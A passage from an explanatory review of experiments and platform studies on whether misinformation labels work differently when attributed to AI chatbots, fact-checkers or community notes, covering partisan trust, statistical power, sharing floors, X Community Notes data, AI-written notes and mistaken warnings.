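This result appears to conflict with the party split over Grok, but Grok has a famous owner, whereas the custom chatbots were new to everyone. Participants also had much more to judge by than the chatbots' politics. They read an explanation of up to 300 words, with sources, and could ask questions, and both chatbots had to cite fact-checkers such as Snopes or Reuters where possible. Someone who reads only "Grok rated this post false" has little except the name to judge by. A political name may matter most when the label gives no reasons, which would reconcile the two results, but an experiment would need to vary both the name and the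 reasons to show this.

The evidence on human fact-checkers is similar. Sian Lee and colleagues found that openly partisan fact-checkers on either side reduced belief in fake headlines by about the same amount. These fact-checkers, too, gave a correction along with the warning.

Politics had a much larger effect on which chatbot people chose. In He's second experiment, 293 people picked one chatbot and used it for every headline. 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates picked the left-leaning one, while 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. The right-leaning chatbot was slightly less accurate, partly because of the outlets it was allowed to search. Across the two experiments, it classified 80–86% of true headlines correctly, compared with 88–91% for the left-leaning one.

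This sorting doesn't happen when a platform attaches labels itself, but it can on X, where readers who tag a chatbot choose which one to ask. The political divide may come more from who asks which AI than from how people respond to its answer.

### Warning people that the AI opposes their party

Participants in He's experiments had to work out the chatbot's politics for themselves, but DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, told people directly. In December 2025 and January 2026, they asked 2,144 Americans about economic claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant then briefly discussed one of their own misconceptions with ChatGPT, which had instructions to persuade them truthfully.

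Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources on the opposing political side. A stronger version also described the supposed politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and showed him with Donald Trump (for Democrats) or Nancy Pelosi (for Republicans). Another group read only that AI models can be biased and that companies try to correct this. A control group read nothing.

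In the control group, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger warning it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% smaller change (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The milder warning reduced persuasion by 23%. In the control group, 34.4% of people completely abandoned their misconception, compared with 22.1% after the stronger warning. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general one, so people were responding to the suggestion that ChatGPT favoured the other side, and not merely that it might be biased.

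This is good evidence that a political reputation can make a chatbot less persuasive. The researchers varied the reputation at random and kept the chatbot and its name the same, so the result doesn't depend on comparing people who already trusted ChatGPT with people who didn't. The study also shows how easily an AI can gain a political reputation, since a photograph of the same executive with a different politician was enough to make the warning plausible to either party.

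Republicans in the control group were already more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against them. Yet the stronger warning did not affect the two parties significantly differently, and it did not work only on the strongest partisans. It may have worked because people who had read it wrote more and argued more, instead of losing interest. A short label gives readers less to argue with but also fewer reasons to change their minds, so the 28% figure may overstate or understate the effect of labels.

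ChatGPT kept nearly three-quarters of its persuasive effect even after the stronger warning about its bias. Distrust similarly weakens fact-checker labels without making them useless. But the participants had only just read a brief warning, and years of hearing politicians attack an AI company may reduce its influence more.

### The outlets an AI cites

An AI with no political reputation can still get one from the sources it cites. Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, tested this with 682 Americans. Participants read a false political story that suited either their own side or the other side. An AI then gave its verdict and cited a source from the participant's side, a source from the other side or a third party.

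Participants' views of the verdict and the AI consistently depended on whether the story suited their politics. The politics of the source the AI cited mattered only in some combinations. The correction worked better when the false story suited the participant's side and the AI cited a source from that same side. An example would be a conservative reading a false story that flatters Republicans, with a verdict that cites a conservative outlet.

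This supports the hint in Lee's experiment that a verdict is more convincing when it goes against the source's own side. But with about 114 people in each of the six combinations, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences between them, and the result needs repeating.

Matching the source to the reader's politics would also be hard on a platform, because a label under a public post has to cite the same source to everyone. A chatbot that answers one person can pick sources that person is likely to accept, although this could easily turn into telling people what they want to hear. If a false story flatters Republicans, a conservative outlet may be the best source for the readers most inclined to believe it, and liberal readers, who are already sceptical of the story, need less persuading.

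## Do the differences show up in sharing and on real platforms?

Most of the differences between named sources in these experiments are small, and researchers often couldn't distinguish them from zero. The name may hardly matter, or the experiments may have been too small to detect its effect. Sharing is especially hard to study with a survey, because most people say they wouldn't share a false post even when it has no label. People do share false posts on real platforms, but the labels there differ in much more than the name, so it is hard to isolate the name's effect.

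### How many people it takes to compare two names

Horne's *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* shows how hard it is to compare sources. Before adjustment for participants' age, politics and other traits, the fact-checker label lowered trust in false posts by 0.121 on a scale from −1 to +1, and the AI label lowered it by 0.144. The difference was 0.023, about a fifth of the fact-checker label's effect.

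Detecting a gap a fifth as large takes far more than five times as many people, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, researchers need roughly

people per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ gap)²

Because the formula squares the gap, telling the AI label from the fact-checker label takes (0.121 ÷ 0.023)², or about 28 times as many people as telling the fact-checker label from no label, other things equal. Horne's published effect sizes imply a standard deviation of about 0.34 for people's average ratings, which gives these numbers:

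| Comparison | Gap | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker label and no label | 0.121 | 120 |
| AI and fact-checker labels, adjusted for participants' traits | 0.033 | 1,700 |
| AI and fact-checker labels, unadjusted | 0.023 | 3,400 |

Horne's study had about 410 people per group, enough to show that each label reduced trust. But it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two labels only if that difference was at least 0.066, more than half the fact-checker label's total effect.

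The factor of 28 is only a rough guide, since it falls to about 15 with the adjusted gap. Horne's 95% interval for the unadjusted gap runs from −0.01 to 0.06. Detecting a gap of 0.06 would take four times as many people. The interval also includes zero, and if that is the true gap, there is no difference to detect at any sample size.

Showing each participant both names requires fewer participants. Horne's participants each rated four false posts. If two had carried the AI label and two the fact-checker label, differences between people would have cancelled out, and about 1,500 people could have given as precise a comparison as 6,800. Hegemann's 2025 experiment used this kind of design, which helps explain how she detected a lead of only 1.3 percentage points for AI over fact-checkers. But participants who see several names may start comparing them, which readers can't do on a platform that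 uses only one.

### Most people already say they won't share

In Horne's control group, the average sharing score for four false posts was −3.26, on a scale from −4 (extremely unlikely to share any of them) to +4. That is 0.185 per post above the minimum, and each step on the answer scale was worth 0.5. Even if every higher answer was only one step up, at most 37% of answers were above the minimum. At least 63% were therefore already "extremely unlikely", so no label could have lowered them.

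This floor shrinks both the effect of labels and the differences between sources. Suppose an AI label reduces sharing by 0.05 more than a fact-checker label among people who might share, but only a third of people might. The average gap is then less than 0.02, and detecting it takes about nine times as many participants as detecting a gap of 0.05. In Horne's experiment, AI, fact-checker and platform labels had nearly the same effect on sharing, but this is therefore weak evidence that the named source makes no difference to people who do share.

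The floor also makes the labels look less effective on sharing than they may be. The fact-checker label reduced sharing intention by 0.070 and trust by 0.121. But the fall in sharing intention was about 38% of the largest possible, compared with only about 28% for trust.

Jia and colleagues' study had a similar problem. Its groups' average likelihood of sharing false posts ranged from about 1.4 to 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. In a group averaging 1.4, at least 60% of answers must have been 1. The highest averages came from conservatives reading conservative candidates' posts, so the labels had the most room to reduce sharing there. That may be partly why the fact-checker label had its largest effect on sharing in that group.

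Researchers could recruit people who often share news or use posts that people want to share. Horne did neither and kept participants who seldom shared anything. In Hegemann's simulated feed, participants engaged with more than half of the unlabelled false posts, so labels had plenty of room to reduce engagement.

Belief is also a poor proxy for sharing. In Horne's data, the correlation between trusting false posts and willingness to share them was only 0.3. The label that works best on belief may work no better than the others on sharing, as happened with the AI label in that experiment.

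### Who notices and remembers the label

The named source on a label can influence only people who read it. After viewing the posts, about 90% of Horne's participants who were shown labels said they had noticed them. On average, they correctly identified 60% of the labelled headlines, although they had seen only eight posts a few minutes earlier. Horne did not ask them who had issued the warnings, so the share who noticed the name could be much lower than 90%.

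Horne kept people who missed the labels in the analysis. This preserves the random assignment and gives the average effect of displaying a label, whether or not people notice it. That average is smaller than the effect among people who read the label. If a tenth of participants missed the label, a drop of 0.121 overall means a drop of about 0.134 among the rest.

The measured gap between labels naming different sources could shrink much more. If only half of participants noticed who had made the judgement, the gap would be half as large as it is among those who noticed, and detecting it would take four times as many people. The 60% figure is less of a problem for the estimates, because participants rated each post while they could see its label. They could take a label into account and then forget which headline it was on.

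Jia and colleagues instead excluded people who could not recall their label. Their estimates are therefore closer to the effect of a label that people have read, which is useful for testing whether the named source can matter. Effects on a platform should be smaller, because many users will scroll past the label.

Excluding people after they have seen the labels can also make the groups less alike. Suppose that labels have no effect, and that half of each group are careful readers who rate false posts 3 for accuracy, while the other half are careless readers who rate them 4. Only careless readers forget their label. If excluding those who forget removes a tenth of the fact-checker group and three-tenths of the algorithm group, the remaining averages are 3.44 and 3.29. The algorithm label then seems to lower ratings by about 0.16 more than the fact-checker label does. Its actual advantage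 among Jia's conservatives reading conservative posts was smaller, at 0.13.

Nothing suggests that Jia's groups lost members in exactly this way, but some source names can be more memorable than others. Weikmann's Dutch participants noticed a label from fact-checkers more reliably than one from readers. Testing attention before participants see a label would avoid the problem, because the test would then remove the same kind of person from every group.

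### What happens to posts on X after a note appears

Studies of real posts avoid the floor because they count what people did. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 for which X users had proposed notes. For each of the 6,757 posts on which X displayed a note, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the average's views, likes, replies and reposts closely matched the real post's up to the moment the note appeared. The difference between the two over the next 48 hours is the estimated effect of the note.

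Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, used difference-in-differences. They matched posts that displayed notes with similar posts that did not, then compared how reposting changed in each group. Suppose reposts fall from 100 an hour to 30 on posts with notes, and from 100 to 77 on the matched posts because posts get fewer reposts as they age. The estimated effect of the notes is then a 61% reduction in reposts (30 ÷ 77 − 1 = −61%).

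| | Slaughter and colleagues | Chuai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | March to June 2023 | October 2022 to June 2024 |
| Posts in the data | 40,078 | 237,180 |
| Posts with displayed notes | 6,757 | 36,082 |
| Reposts after the note appeared | −46.1% | −61.2% |
| Reposts in total | −11.6% | −14.9% |

Chuai's 14.9% average counts each post equally. The same posts averaged 1,792 reposts, compared with a predicted 2,222 without notes, so notes prevented about 19% of the total reposts predicted for these posts.

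These are large effects, but X did not display notes at random. Raters may approve a note at about the time news reports debunk the same claim. Both teams checked for such problems. Slaughter and colleagues tested for an effect in the hour before each note appeared and found none. They also got similar results when they compared noted posts only with posts whose undisplayed notes had scored well. X ran a randomised test in which notes reduced individual users' likes and reposts by 25–34%. That figure could understate the effect on a post's total spread, because someone who doesn't repost also keeps the post from followers who might have passed it on.

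Neither team varied the named source. Every displayed note in both studies came with an explanation, usually a link, and the name of a community. The notes reduced reposts, but we can't tell from either study how much the community's name contributed, or whether the same text would have worked better under the name of fact-checkers or AI. To find out, X would have to randomly assign users to see the same note under different names.

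The studies give some evidence on whether partisans reject notes. Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced reposts almost equally among left-leaning (62.5%) and right-leaning (62.6%) users. Slaughter and colleagues estimated a larger reduction on right-leaning posts (55.1%) than on left-leaning ones (41.8%), though they warn that such comparisons may reflect other differences between the posts. In Chuai's data, notes had less effect on users who had interacted with the author before, reducing their reposts by 58.6%, compared with 68.2% among those who hadn't.

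A drop in reposts doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people believe the post. In Slaughter's data, likes fell by 44.1% after a note appeared but views fell by only 13.5%, so most people who would have seen the post still saw it. Some may have believed it but not wanted to endorse it publicly with a correction attached.

Chuai and colleagues cite internal Meta data in which labels on false election posts reduced total sharing by about 8%, compared with 14.9% for X's notes. They also cite a company claim that labelling and demoting fact-checked posts reduced later sharing by about 80%, compared with 61.2% for X's notes. But the 80% also reflects the demotion, which X did not impose, so these figures can't show whose labels reduce sharing more.

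### Raters could see which notes AI wrote

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested an AI writer on X between November 2025 and January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors.

The comparison can show an effect of the named source only if raters knew which notes came from AI. Li and Bakker write that X clearly labels these notes as AI-created, and raters could see the purple text on the rating form, though some may have overlooked it.

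Raters preferred the AI notes to the human ones. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher. The difference was almost the same among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters, so there was no sign here that an AI's name appeals especially to conservatives.

Raters slightly preferred AI notes to human notes overall. When the same person rated both kinds of note on the same post, 71.0% of the comparisons were ties, the AI note got the higher rating in 15.8%, and the human note did in 13.2%.

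Li and Bakker could not randomise authorship, and the AI and human notes differed. AI notes were longer, averaging 36 words to the human notes' 27, and included more links to more reliable sources. Raters called them argumentative or biased less often. Better writing could, for example, have raised the AI notes' ratings by 0.15 points while the AI marking lowered them by 0.05, or the marking could also have raised them. The results show that raters will approve notes openly marked as AI-written, but not whether the marking raised or lowered their ratings. X could test this by hiding the marking from some raters at random.

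Li and Bakker also did not measure whether anyone believed the original post less or decided not to repost it.

Although these AI notes got better ratings, X displayed 13.1% of them, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. The AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. Later notes get fewer ratings, and the scoring system holds back notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly but significantly higher.

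R Street Institute found the opposite pattern across the whole programme from September 2025 to March 2026, when X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. The human notes in its data covered all kinds of posts, including obscure ones that few raters see, whereas those in Li and Bakker's data were all on posts that users had already flagged. The choice of posts can therefore change whether human or AI writers appear to do better.

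### Speed and coverage can outweigh the name

Attribution experiments put every label on the same posts at the same moment. Real labellers differ in how quickly they respond and how many posts they reach, and the effect on total sharing depends heavily on both:

total reduction = share of reposts still to come × reduction after the label appears

In Slaughter's data, notes cut later reposts by 46.1% but total reposts by only 11.6%, because only about a quarter of reposts were still to come when the note appeared. If a more trusted name made the note a tenth more effective, it would cut later reposts by 50.7% and total reposts by 12.8%. Showing the original note when half the reposts were still to come would cut the total by 23%.

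Notes that appeared within 12 hours of the post prevented 24.9% of its total reposts, while those that took more than 47 hours prevented 0.1%. Very late notes were followed by an increase in views, perhaps because they drew attention to old posts. Chuai and colleagues found that a typical note appeared after 18.1 hours, but posts with notes got half of their first 36 hours' reposts within about six hours. They estimated that displaying every note two hours after posting would have reduced total reposts by 52.3%.

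AI can write notes quickly if the platform gives it early access to posts. Miller and colleagues report that when X's own AI writer and another writer both proposed notes that stayed up on the same post, the AI was first 60% of the time. But raters still have to approve each note, and R Street Institute found no significant difference in the median time to a verdict, which was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes. If posts still spread as they did in Chuai's data, a note written at the moment of posting would typically appear after about half the reposts had happened.

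*Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research in which 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never displayed one. AI writers have increased the number of posts that do. Miller and colleagues report that 42% of posts with a displayed note in June 2026 had no human-written proposal, while 30% had no AI-written one. X would have labelled fewer posts if it had relied on either kind of writer alone.

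Less persuasive labels can prevent more reposts if they appear sooner and on more posts. Suppose 1,000 false posts would each get 100 reposts. Fact-checkers label 100 of the posts when a quarter of their reposts are still to come. Their labels halve the remaining reposts, preventing 1,250. An algorithm labels 500 posts when three-quarters of their reposts are still to come. Naming an algorithm as the source is less persuasive, so these labels cut the remaining reposts by only 40%, but they prevent 15,000.

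The algorithm's mistakes could spoil this advantage. If the 1,000 false posts appear among 99,000 true ones, and the algorithm wrongly labels 1% of the true posts, it puts 990 mistaken warnings on the platform alongside 500 correct ones. Experiments that label only known false posts don't measure the effect of these mistaken warnings. Human approval reduces such errors on X, but takes time. AI writers also make the subtler mistake of correcting jokes and opinions. In Li and Bakker's test, raters who found fault with a note chose "not needed" as a reason 36.6% of the time for AI notes and 25.7% for human ones.

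### How people respond to mistaken warnings

In *From TikTok to Telegram*, Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some warnings are wrong. They showed 1,004 Americans 18 posts, half of them false, in simulations of X, TikTok or Telegram. Some participants saw a professional fact-check or a community note, which were designed to look alike. Others saw "indicators", a list of warning signs such as dramatic music, with a statement that an algorithm or a human evaluator had judged the post probably false. The remaining groups saw a prompt to think about accuracy, a video about manipulation techniques, or nothing.

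Every type except the video also had a version with errors, which missed three of the nine false posts and put warnings on two of the nine true ones. Participants who saw this version therefore got eight warnings, a quarter of them wrong. Hartwig and colleagues acknowledge that recent detection systems have lower error rates, and that professional fact-checkers would probably make far fewer mistakes.

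When the warnings were always right, fact-checks and indicators significantly lowered the perceived accuracy of false posts, and community notes had a weaker effect. When the warnings included errors, no intervention had a significant effect, and Hartwig said in an interview for ATHENE's *New study* (2026) that the positive effect "disappeared completely". Participants also found the versions with errors less helpful and more annoying. No intervention significantly reduced sharing intentions, even without errors.

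"Disappeared completely" is stronger than the design can support. The study had 30 groups of about 33 people. Even with the three platforms combined, each version of an intervention had only about 100 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. An effect that fell by half could easily have stopped being significant.

Participants need not have lost trust in the warnings, either. If a warning lowers a false post's perceived accuracy by 0.6 points in both versions, the average drop is 0.6 when all nine false posts are labelled and 0.4 when three are missed, because fewer posts carry a warning. For the indicators, the drop could be even smaller, because the version with errors marked the missed posts as probably accurate. Comparing only the six false posts that carried correct warnings in both versions would show whether the mistakes also made people doubt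 the correct warnings.

A mistake can reduce people's trust only if they notice it, and participants in He's experiments often accepted chatbots' wrong verdicts. A platform's users may learn of errors later, from the news or from the person whose post was wrongly labelled, and this could change how they respond to the labeller's name. Horne cites earlier research in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. If people forgive human fact-checkers more readily, an AI label that works well in a single session without errors could become less effective than a fact-checker's label after months of use. Testing this would require an experiment that varied the labeller's name and error rate and followed the same people over time.
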